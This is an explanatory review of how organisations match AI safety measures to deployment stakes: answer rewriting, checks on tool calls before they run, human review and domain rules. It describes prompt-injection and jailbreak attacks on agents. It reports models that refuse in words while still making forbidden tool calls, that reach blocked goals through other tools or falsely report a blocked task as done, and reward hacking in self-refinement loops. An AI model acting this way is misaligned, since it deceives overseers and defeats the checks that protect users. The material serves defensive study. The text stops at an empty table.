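# Matching AI safety measures to the stakes of a deployment: rewriting, checks before actions, human review and domain rules

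## What does it mean to match safety measures to the stakes?

Organisations increasingly use AI systems in their services. Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply. Many deployments turn the model into an agent, which pursues a task through a series of tool calls. Each tool call is a request to run a program or service, for example to send an email or delete a file. Both agents and simpler systems make mistakes, and attackers can manipulate them. An organisation can respond by rewriting bad answers, checking all actions or only the doubtful ones before they run, asking a person, or restricting what the system may do in a given field.

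Each safety measure makes a system less useful, slows it down, or takes money or staff attention, so few organisations can apply all of them to everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that once agents carry out long chains of actions, people cannot approve each one, so when they step in must depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The same reasoning applies to automatic checks.

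### From a message to an effect

A shopper might tell a retailer's support assistant, which can issue refunds, that a kettle arrived broken and ask for the money back. The retailer's software combines that message with its standing instructions and the order details, then sends them to the model, which usually runs on its provider's servers. The model may write an answer, perhaps asking for a photograph, or produce a tool call containing the name of the refund tool, the order number and an amount. The tool call doesn't move any money until other software acts on it. *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers, explains that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, the deploying organisation's code or the provider's servers carry it out, and the result is returned to the conversation.

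Whoever runs a tool has the last chance to refuse a request to use it. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the deploying organisation's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on the provider's servers. A refund tool is a client tool, so the retailer's code receives the request and can refuse it. For web search, the retailer depends on the controls the provider offers.

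The first place to apply a safety measure is the text. A guard is a separate model or program that judges an output or a proposed tool call. It can read the shopper's message before the model does, or the answer before the shopper does. Suppose the answer promises a refund that the shop does not offer. Under block-and-retry, the software discards the answer and the model tries again without being told why. Under self-repair, the model that wrote the answer is told what was wrong and revises it. Under server-side remediation, the safety service rewrites the answer with its own model before delivery, so the shopper reads text from a model that the retailer may not have chosen or tested. Researchers compare these methods by their convergence, the share of failing answers that pass the evaluation after repair.

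A measure can also act between a tool call and its execution. In pre-action evaluation, a guard checks the proposed call. The evaluation is mandatory if it covers every call and selective if it covers only some. Confidence-based triage is one way to select calls, and it can also be used for texts. An evaluator that uses little compute checks every case, and its confidence determines which cases get a fuller check. In human-in-the-loop review, the system waits for a person's decision. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* illustrates this with a support agent that tries to cancel an order. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes from there once someone has approved or rejected the cancellation.

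Safety checks can easily miss an agent's tool calls. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a retailer that wants to check every refund has to attach the check to the refund tool. Microsoft's platform can scan the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. But controls assigned to an agent fully replace those assigned to its underlying model, so if the agent's controls don't cover tool calls, nothing scans them, however strict the model's own settings are.

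A domain policy is a rule for one field of work that states what the system may do and under what conditions. The retailer might cap refunds at £50. It could write the cap into the model's instructions, or build it into the refund tool so that larger requests fail. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, prefers built-in limits and advises more monitoring or human review where limits are less reliable.

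Once an action has taken effect, safety measures can only help detect and repair errors, and they work only if the harm can still be prevented or undone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) traces a single act from permission through to recovery and appeal, and gives an example of incomplete recovery in which a rollback restores a code repository but a message the agent sent stays public.

Every check can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless cases it stops.

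### What makes the stakes high

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, adds reversibility. When choosing between measures, it helps to divide risk further into severity, reversibility, blast radius, frequency and the time it takes to notice an error.

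Severity is how bad the outcome is if the action is wrong. Security tests of agents often ignore it. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) notes that a standard test gives the same score to an agent that saved an attacker's note in a private file and to one that gave an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. Owiredu-Ashley proposes a scale instead, from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions). An irreversible action that affects only the current user is L3, one that reaches another party is L4, and one that expands somebody's access rights is L5. For example, permanently deleting the user's own file ranks below sharing it with a stranger.

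Reversibility is harder to establish than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state must have been recorded in full, the party that acted must already have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A refund to the wrong account fails the second condition because the retailer needs someone else's cooperation to recover the money. A sent email fails the third, even if backups exist. The paper also separates reversibility from severity, because an action that someone can later put right may do serious harm in the meantime.

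Blast radius is how much damage an action can do if it is wrong, and it depends heavily on permissions. The cyber agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the remedy as nested limits on processes, files, network access, request rates and spending, but notes that tighter limits also reduce what the agent can do.

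Even a low error rate produces many errors when a system runs often enough. A system that labels a million items a day and errs once in a thousand produces a thousand wrong labels daily. That volume also rules out some safety measures, such as having a person check every label.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the further it can spread. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads to ordering too much or too little stock at later steps in a supply chain. Attackers can also delay detection. In one of the cyber agencies' scenarios, an intruder uses a procurement agent's trusted identity to change contracts and send payments, so the audit logs look legitimate.

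Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA published, turned such considerations into rules. It scored every type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

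The sorting is broadly sensible, but Dayos may go too far in calling the whole lowest tier fully reversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, a grant of access is reversible only until somebody uses it. If the agent grants access to the wrong person and it is revoked two weeks later, that person still knows what they read.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) provides the best available data on agents in ordinary use. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email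 to a customer.

Anthropic's model, Claude, produced these figures by reading each call with its instructions and conversation history. Staff checked part of the work by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved but sometimes found one where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. Claude also could not tell real operations from security tests, or see reviews done later in a customer's systems. Because Anthropic sampled calls, not deployments, long coding sessions with hundreds of file edits have a large effect on the figures. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls sampled.

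Waghmare and Sufi counted tools and got a very different number. They placed 115 of the 536 tools in their registry, or 21.5%, in the strictest of five reversibility classes, using draft labels they prepared with AI assistance. The two results are compatible, since an agent may have an email tool but use it only once for every hundred files it reads. Together they suggest that dangerous calls are rare even though dangerous tools are common, which favours checking those calls closely if they can be recognised in advance.

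However, the average is a poor guide to any one deployment. The 0.8% amounts to roughly 8,000 calls in the sample, and an assistant used mainly to write to customers would have a far higher share. Human involvement also fell as tasks grew harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

### The RAIL Guard guidance

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) makes a concrete proposal for matching measures to deployments. Its system scores answers on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and reliability, and has failing answers rewritten. It also gives proposed tool calls a verdict of allow, warn or block. The paper reports experiments on four commercial models and then gives deployment guidance in four parts.

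For high-stakes domains, they recommend that the safety service rewrite failing answers (server-side remediation) and that a guard judge every tool call before it runs (mandatory pre-action evaluation). They recommend self-repair and selective pre-action evaluation for balanced deployments, and confidence-based triage for high-throughput ones. For system administration, they recommend domain-specific policies, with human review for high-risk tools.

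All three authors work at Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the software they tested. *RAIL Score Python SDK*, its page on the public Python package index PyPI, describes the software as the official client for the company's scoring service, with rewriting done either on the server or by the customer's own model. The advice for high-stakes work therefore points towards a kind of service their employer supplies. They have released their prompts and scores, so others can check the analysis, but the guidance still needs evidence from people with no stake in the product.

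"High-stakes" describes consequences, "high-throughput" describes volume, and system administration is a field of work, so one deployment can fall under all three. The guidance gives no order of precedence among them, and no test for when a deployment counts as balanced.

### Four deployments

The first of four examples is a clinic's assistant that answers patients and reads their records, which is high-stakes work by any reading of the guidance. A wrong answer about a medicine can injure someone, and the patient may act on it before staff see it. Reading a record doesn't change the database, but if the assistant shows it to the wrong person, restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure. In Anthropic's sample, retrieving patient records had an average risk score of 4.4 out of 10, among the higher scores listed.

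The retailer's support assistant is closer to the balanced case. One mistaken refund costs little if the tool enforces a cap, and the shopper or the accounts department will probably notice many of the errors. The danger is that the assistant repeats a mistake many times or gives an attacker a way into neighbouring systems. The cyber agencies describe a hypothetical support agent whose compromised scheduling component lets an attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

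A bulk text service that labels a million product reviews a day has almost the opposite profile. It calls no tools, a wrong label does little harm, and the service can redo it. But at ten seconds per review, people would need nearly 2,800 hours to check a single day's labels, and a consistent error against one kind of product could go unnoticed for weeks.

An agent that maintains cloud servers may spend most of its calls reading logs or measuring load, but a single wrong command can take every service offline or delete the backups needed to restore them. The guidance would let such an agent use high-risk tools once a person has approved. Dayos is stricter and keeps its agent away from production deployments altogether.

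## What happens when a failing answer is rewritten instead of blocked?

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's AI assistant whether to take a double dose after missing one, and it answers yes without checking which medicine. If a guard blocks that answer, the patient gets no answer. Verma and colleagues built RAIL Guard to rewrite such answers and deliver the improved version.

### The RAIL Guard loop

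An evaluator first scores the answer from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- fairness: equal treatment and freedom from stereotypes
- safety: no harmful content or dangerous instructions
- reliability: factual accuracy, consistency and honesty about uncertainty
- transparency: visible reasoning, stated limits and cited sources
- privacy: careful handling of personal data
- accountability: whether someone could audit the answer later, and whether it acknowledges the role of AI
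- inclusivity: a range of perspectives, in accessible language
- user impact: helpfulness and support for a decision

The evaluator has two modes. Basic mode combines small classifiers with simple rules and is fast. In deep mode, a language model reasons through the answer and adds explanations, issues and suggested improvements for each dimension. Both modes attach a confidence estimate to the scores, so answers can be triaged by confidence.

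In the experiments, an answer failed if its overall score was below 7.0. The missed-dose answer would probably lose points on reliability and safety, with a note that the right advice depends on the medicine. Under server-side remediation, the service adds that feedback to the instructions for its own rewriting model, a safety-tuned version of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The instructions also require the rewrite to satisfy all eight dimensions. The evaluator then scores the rewrite, and the loop repeats until the answer passes or three rounds are complete.

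Self-repair follows the same loop, except that the customer's own model rewrites the answer. Block-and-retry uses the evaluator only to pass or block each answer and allows up to three new attempts.

The overall score combines the dimensions, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, an answer that scores 3 for safety and 8 for everything else averages 7.4 and passes. Customers can change the weights, and a clinic would need to give safety at least 30% of the total, as an example on PyPI does. That weighting would lower the same answer's score to 6.5.

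### How often answers failed, and how often repair worked

Three domain experts wrote 1,200 prompts for the first experiment, 200 each for healthcare, finance, law, education, customer support and code generation. Ordinary requests made up 60%, borderline cases 25%, and deliberate attempts to provoke a bad answer 15%. Verma and colleagues gave the prompts to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, and obtained 4,276 usable answers. Most of the unusable answers came from GPT-5.2 on code and customer support, where content filtering left the text empty or malformed.

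Of the 4,276 answers, 426 (10.0%) scored below 7.0. The rate ranged from 5.4% for Gemini to 17.0% for GPT-5.2. Borderline prompts produced more failures than hostile ones. The researchers attribute this to models refusing the hostile prompts.

These scores lie close together, with a mean of 7.45 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so a slightly different pass mark would change the number of failures considerably. Few of the failing answers were dangerous. About 38 answers, or 0.9% of the total, failed on safety, compared with 19.9% on reliability and 15.6% on user impact.

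The second experiment ran all 426 failing answers through each of the three methods. Verma and colleagues calculated convergence twice, once on all eight dimensions and once on the five they call "fixable". Those five exclude transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which nearly every answer failed. A separate judge, GPT-5.2, rated each answer's utility from 1 to 5, averaging its marks for helpfulness, specificity, actionability, completeness and tone.

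| Method | Convergence, eight dimensions | Convergence, five "fixable" dimensions | Mean final score | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side remediation | 96.9% | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |
| Self-repair | 60.3% | 86.6% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 79.8% | 6.72 | 4.74 |

The headline comparison, 96.9% against 49.1%, combines the effect of feedback with the effect of a different model. Comparing self-repair with block-and-retry is a better guide to what feedback adds, because both use the original model. Self-repair does better by 11 percentage points on eight dimensions and 7 on five, though the two methods' mean final scores are almost identical. The gap between self-repair and server-side remediation is much larger, but remediation uses a different model with standing instructions to satisfy the eight dimensions.

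A better prompt might achieve part of that gain. The original models were given a neutral instruction to be a helpful assistant. Verma and colleagues did not test a prompt that described the eight dimensions, nor did they run the rewriting model without feedback, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain a customer could get more cheaply.

Server-side remediation also made the failing answers less useful, lowering their mean utility by 22.3%, from 4.70, which is close to the maximum, to 3.65. Many of the rewrites scored between 1 and 3. They also strayed further from the original meaning than self-repaired answers did, with a similarity of 0.758 against 0.872 on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning.

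Verma and colleagues say that self-repair causes no significant loss of utility (p = 0.177), but the test behind this figure compares self-repair with block-and-retry, not repaired answers with the originals. The conclusion is probably still right, since mean utility rose slightly after repair, from 4.70 to 4.78 out of 5. However, the judge's scores for the failing answers were already so high that they had little room to rise.

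Results differed widely between fields:

| Domain | Failing answers | Server-side remediation | Self-repair | Block-and-retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 175 | 93.1% | 46.9% | 33.1% |
| Law | 129 | 100% | 67.4% | 59.7% |
| Finance | 59 | 98.3% | 72.9% | 52.5% |
| Healthcare | 27 | 100% | 59.3% | 48.1% |
| Customer support | 22 | 100% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Education | 14 | 100% | 57.1% | 64.3% |

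Code and law account for 71% of the failures, so the overall figures mostly reflect those two domains. In customer support, self-repair and block-and-retry each fixed 21 of 22 answers. On that small sample, the retailer would gain nothing by explaining the fault to the model. In education, self-repair fixed only one fewer answer than block-and-retry.

Self-repair left 169 answers below the threshold, and 21 of these (12.4%) ended up worse than they began. That is about 5% of all the answers it tried to repair. Software can easily limit this damage by keeping every version and delivering the one with the highest score. The example code for server-side rewriting on PyPI does something like this, returning a result labelled "best content".

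### Why three dimensions resist rewriting

Of all 4,276 answers, 93.0% failed on transparency, 92.8% on accountability and 82.5% on inclusivity, with similar rates in every model and field. Rewriting did not raise scores on these three dimensions, and it lowered accountability scores. Verma and colleagues attribute 112 of self-repair's 169 failures to the same three dimensions.

They call these dimensions "structural" because the causes lie outside the text of any one answer. Sources are the clearest example. If the assistant wrote its missed-dose advice without consulting a document, a rewriting model has no real source to cite, and pressure to add a citation may lead it to invent one. Rewriting also can't create an audit trail afterwards, because the trail consists of records that the surrounding software keeps, such as which model answered and what it had read.

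For transparency, they propose retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. For accountability, they propose an explicit statement that an AI is involved. For inclusivity, they propose more diverse training. They did not test any of these remedies.

The word "structural" may be too strong, though. When almost every answer from every model fails a test, the test may be at fault. It is unclear what range of perspectives correct code should show, and nobody had asked the models for sources. Disclosure doesn't require a new architecture, since a clinic can state that AI is involved in a fixed line above the conversation. Retrieval is the most useful of the three proposals for high-stakes work, because it gives staff and patients something to check the answer against.

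The high failure rates also show that the 96.9% does not mean answers passed on every dimension. An answer scored on eight dimensions "converges" when its overall score reaches 7.0, even if its transparency and accountability scores remain well below that.

### What earlier work shows about self-critique

Rewriting guided by criticism is older than RAIL Guard. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and developers train it on the results. Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, applied a similar cycle to a model already in use, with no further training. But Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models often failed to improve their own reasoning without good outside feedback.

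Later evidence suggests that models' main difficulty is finding the fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3%, and repeated revision added only 1.8 points. When told which criteria their answers had missed, most large models scored above 90% within five rounds, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. Small models benefited much less.

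This supports telling a model what was wrong, provided the criticism is correct and specific. Lee and colleagues drew most of their checklists from reference answers, and outside experts approved 96.1% of the checklist items they examined. RAIL Guard's criticism is a model's judgment, often on a question with no agreed answer, which may be why feedback added so little there.

Criticism from an imperfect judge can also make a text worse. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model played both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay and suggested changes, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Human readers scored the essays with the same rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed while the human scores levelled off and then fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only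 on grammar and punctuation.

A second copy of the judge, given each essay without its history, stayed close to the human scores. The gap between judge and human scores was also insignificant when author and judge were given different amounts of the history, and the effect was weaker with GPT-4. An organisation that uses a repair loop can therefore have a fresh evaluator, with no access to earlier drafts, make the final decision.

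### Do the results justify rewriting in a clinic?

Verma and colleagues base their advice for high-stakes domains on the 96.9% convergence rate. In healthcare, rewriting succeeded on all 27 failing answers, but a method that failed one time in ten would still succeed 27 times in a row about 6% of the time. The sample is also lopsided, because 19 of the 27 answers came from GPT-5.2, which failed on 9.5% of 200 healthcare prompts.

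A more serious problem is that the same evaluator wrote the feedback and judged the result. The conditions are milder than in the essay experiment, since the service has a dedicated rewriting model and the median answer needed only two rounds. But the two automatic judges in the RAIL Guard experiments gave conflicting scores. The evaluator's scores for the five fixable dimensions rose under every method, including the score for user impact, which covers helpfulness and actionability. GPT-5.2, rating much the same qualities, marked the server's rewrites down by more than a point out of five. At least one judge must be wrong about whether the rewrites helped the user, and no human rated them. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with human experts still needs to be done.

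The improvement is modest even on the evaluator's own scale. The mean final score of 7.24 is barely above the pass mark and below the 7.45 average for all answers before any repair. Scores from the evaluator's basic and deep modes correlate only moderately (0.456), so an answer that narrowly passes in one mode may well fail in the other.

In medicine, the loss of utility is a safety problem. A patient who has taken too much of a drug needs to know whether to call an ambulance. A rewrite that replaces the specific warning signs with advice to talk to a professional may score well for safety and still delay treatment. Verma and colleagues give no utility figures by field, so a clinic can't tell whether its answers would lose more or less utility than the 22.3% average. How much loss is acceptable depends on how harmful the original answers were.

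Convergence also doesn't count the answers that the evaluator should have failed but passed. If the evaluator gives a confident falsehood about a drug interaction a score of 8, the rewriting loop never starts. The experiment began with answers the evaluator had rejected, so it could not measure this miss rate, which is probably the most important number for a clinic.

The results support checking a clinic's answers and withholding those that fail, but not automatically sending patients the server's rewrite. Only 27 of about 800 healthcare answers failed, so a clinic could reasonably withhold each one, show the patient a short text that clinicians had approved in advance, and pass the question to staff. A trial in which clinicians compared original and rewritten answers without knowing which was which could change that judgement, and it would not be expensive.

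### Training models to give safe partial answers

Model providers face the same choice between blocking and repairing, and OpenAI has moved part of the repair into training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse, and a change of wording could change the decision. It supplied detailed specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the wording was more suspicious.

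The newer method judges the answer instead of the request. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail (a "safe completion"), and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the reward each one earns. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but seriously violates the policy, so that s = 0. It earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe general answer with h = 0.6 earns 0.6. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. RAIL Guard's combined score has no such protection.

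Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training and giving both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version with safe-completion training gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activities.

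An AI model graded those answers, but the researchers also ran a human comparison, which RAIL Guard lacks. Three to five reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is much better evidence that repair can preserve usefulness, although it comes from the company that sells the model.

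*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model so that it still refuses where it should, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses safe completion as its primary metric for difficult conversations, measured as the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies do not forbid. A model could score well by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measures needless refusals. Astra improved on earlier models on both measures. OpenAI applies stricter limits for users under 18 in areas such as eating disorders and emotional reliance.

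Most of this work concerns requests that could help someone do harm. It would not catch the missed-dose error, where the patient asks a legitimate question and the model gets the answer wrong. An October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model addresses a problem closer to the clinic's. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how the model responds to people in distress and cut the share of inadequate responses by 65–80%.

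### Sending the request to a different model

Providers can also pass a sensitive request to another model. Anthropic does this to keep its most capable models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, classifiers can stop a request before the model has written anything or partway through its answer. If the developer has turned on fallback, another model then answers, either one that Anthropic recommends for that type of request or one from the developer's own list of up to three. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it. Later requests in that conversation usually go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

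In Anthropic's own apps, automatic switching to another model is on by default, and users see a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the substitute for biology and chemistry, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The company set the biology filter so broadly that it advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to another model.

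OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar method, in which classifiers sent suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. They also sent some legitimate work there by mistake. When additional safety checks apply to an account, a newer control may let the user choose whether to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently.

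OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which is more capable and takes longer to work through the context before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model for each message. He said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who didn't think to ask might never learn of the change.

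Rerouting a question to another model produces a new answer, which avoids the blandness that can come from editing a text to satisfy an evaluator. But the new answer may be less informed, and it can be just as wrong. Anthropic expects Opus to give helpful answers to most legitimate requests that Fable blocks, but gives no measurements.

The effect on the clinic depends largely on which model it starts with. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 still answers everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but dual-use requests in fields such as toxicology go to another model. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document in a patient's record could trigger a switch even if the patient's question was harmless. A clinic that builds its own assistant can limit the risk by choosing a fallback model it has already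 tested on medical questions, or by leaving fallback off and sending refused questions to staff.

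## What does checking every action before it runs prevent?

Rewriting can repair an answer before anyone reads it, but a tool call takes effect as soon as software runs it. Pre-action evaluation is meant to catch bad calls before they run. Experiments from 2026 suggest that it can stop nearly all calls that break an explicit rule and most calls that an attacker has planted, but results for other unsafe calls are mixed.

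### What the guard reads

Conventional software ties a permission to a logged-in user and a particular operation. That is not enough for an agent, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), because planning steps, retrieved documents, earlier tool results and other agents can come between the user's request and the eventual tool call.

Suppose the retailer's assistant reads a product review in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send all refunds to a certain account, which is called a prompt injection. The resulting refund call has a valid order number and a plausible amount, so a guard that reads only the call has no basis for stopping it. A guard that also reads the conversation can detect that the account number came from the review, not the shopper.

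Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the guard's task as a function:

y = f(a, H, u, T)

Here a is the proposed call and the agent's reasoning, H is the history of earlier calls and their results, u is the user's request, T is the set of tool descriptions, and y is the verdict. RAIL Guard takes much the same input, plus a risk class for each tool. It returns a verdict of allow, warn or block, with a risk score and an explanation. A warning changes nothing by itself, so an organisation has to decide what it should trigger, such as a log entry or a question to a member of staff.

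*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a guard that uses fixed rules instead of a model. Before every tool call, the software that runs the agent checks a signed list of the tools and limits that apply to that agent, then applies the rules for that tool. A sample policy for refunds denies the call if the amount exceeds the limit, the shop doesn't support the currency, or the reason code is not on the approved list. If the rules are missing or the service is down, the call fails. Besides allowing or denying a call, the specification lets the guard pass it to a person, but the accompanying software did not yet implement this.

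Because these checks sit outside the model, an attacker who persuades the model gains nothing unless the rules also permit the call. Uchibeke, who works at APort Technologies and designed the system, offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could defeat it. Attackers talked the model into misbehaving 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but all 879 attempts failed under a restrictive one. The second result shows that a strict rule withstands attacks, but how much legitimate work it blocks depends on how well it is written.

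### How a refusal returns to the agent

A guard can end the task when it finds an unsafe action, or it can refuse the action and let the agent try something else. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses the second approach for agents that operate a desktop computer. Before each action, the guard reads the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is allowed, it runs; otherwise the guard sends back a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same screen. If the guard rejects the original proposal and two revisions, the task ends and counts as a failure.

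Ending a task as soon as a guard detects a possible attack is safe, but it also stops the legitimate work in which a prompt injection usually appears. Mou and colleagues tested this with an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and a standard set of office-style tasks containing injected instructions. Without a guard, 56% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 27% of the users' tasks. A system that aborted on detection cut successful attacks to about 1% but also reduced completed tasks to 21%. When the same guard model returned feedback instead, attacks still succeeded only about 1% of the time, and completed tasks rose to 43%. The aborting system also had an extra input filter, so the difference in completed tasks, though large, may not be entirely due to the feedback.

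The content of the feedback matters too. In another test by Mou and colleagues, 86.5% of injected attacks succeeded against an unguarded agent. This fell to 26% when the agent received only a safety rating for each call, and to 7% when it also received the guard's analysis of the request and the suspected attack. Explanations helped far more here than when RAIL Guard asked models to repair their answers, probably because this feedback identifies a specific problem, that an instruction came from a web page or a tool result rather than from the user.

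Returning a refusal also carries risks. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports preliminary observations that some models stop after a refusal, while others try to reach the same end through a different tool. In extreme cases, a model reported completing a task that the guard had blocked. The retailer's own software should therefore tell the shopper whether a refund went through, without relying on the assistant's account.

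### Why checking only the text can miss a dangerous call

Reading what an agent writes and stopping it when the text looks wrong would be simpler than checking every action, but this depends on whether the text reliably shows what tool calls the agent will make. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this by giving six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, requests for forbidden data or actions in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Most requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The tools were mock-ups that returned invented records.

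All six models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call. One wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols and, in the same run, queried clinical data and exported a document. Even when the standing instructions told the models to check that each call was authorised, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of the runs. GPT-5.2 had the worst result when its instructions encouraged it to use tools, with 211 of its 266 refusals accompanied by a forbidden call.

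Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the text after the last tool call, so a model that fetched a patient's record and then declined to show it counted as refusing while acting. In a clinic, that would still be unauthorised access, but it would do much less harm than disclosing the record. Failures without any refusal were more common than refusing while acting. With neutral instructions, five of the six models made a forbidden call and then displayed personal data in more than 40% of runs.

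In the RAIL Guard experiment, Verma and colleagues counted one such contradiction in 1,600 runs without a guard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to let every user of a computer read the file that stores its password hashes, but at the same time issued a call that would give one group of users access to the file. This case is debatable because that setting is the default on some Linux systems.

Verma and colleagues suggest that newer models may have closed the gap, that their scenarios were less subtle, and that their definition was stricter because it required the refusal and the call to coincide. The first explanation cannot fully account for the difference, because both studies tested GPT-5.2, and with neutral instructions it refused in its text while still acting in 21% of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs. The scenarios and the definition probably account for most of the difference. An agent's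 text is therefore an unreliable guide to its actions under attack, but the stronger reason to check calls is that agents often make unsafe ones without objecting.

Cartagena and Teixeira also found that adding three sentences on authorisation and privacy to the standing instructions raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 made no forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. Blocking did reduce the display of personal data, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model. An organisation can use both measures, since instructions reduce the number of attempts and blocking stops some of the rest.

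A guard can check an agent's actions with or without reading its reasoning. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it, but then asked for four production passwords and keys on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. Reading this reasoning would have given a guard a clear warning. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan instead hide the agent's stated intentions from their guard, so that it judges each action against the user's original instruction. The reasoning gives a guard more evidence, but an agent that has accepted an attacker's story may well repeat it convincingly in its reasoning. Neither study compares the two designs.

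### RAIL Guard's tool-call experiment

The advice to check every call in high-stakes work is based on the third experiment by Verma and colleagues. They wrote 400 scenarios, 80 each for financial transactions, healthcare data, email, system administration, and files and databases. Three annotators agreed on whether each scenario was safe. The researchers then tested four models on all 400 scenarios under four conditions: no guard, a guard that checked only the agent's text, a guard that checked each tool call before it ran, and the same tool-call guard with a chance for the agent to revise its plan. The table gives the percentage of unsafe executions.

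| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
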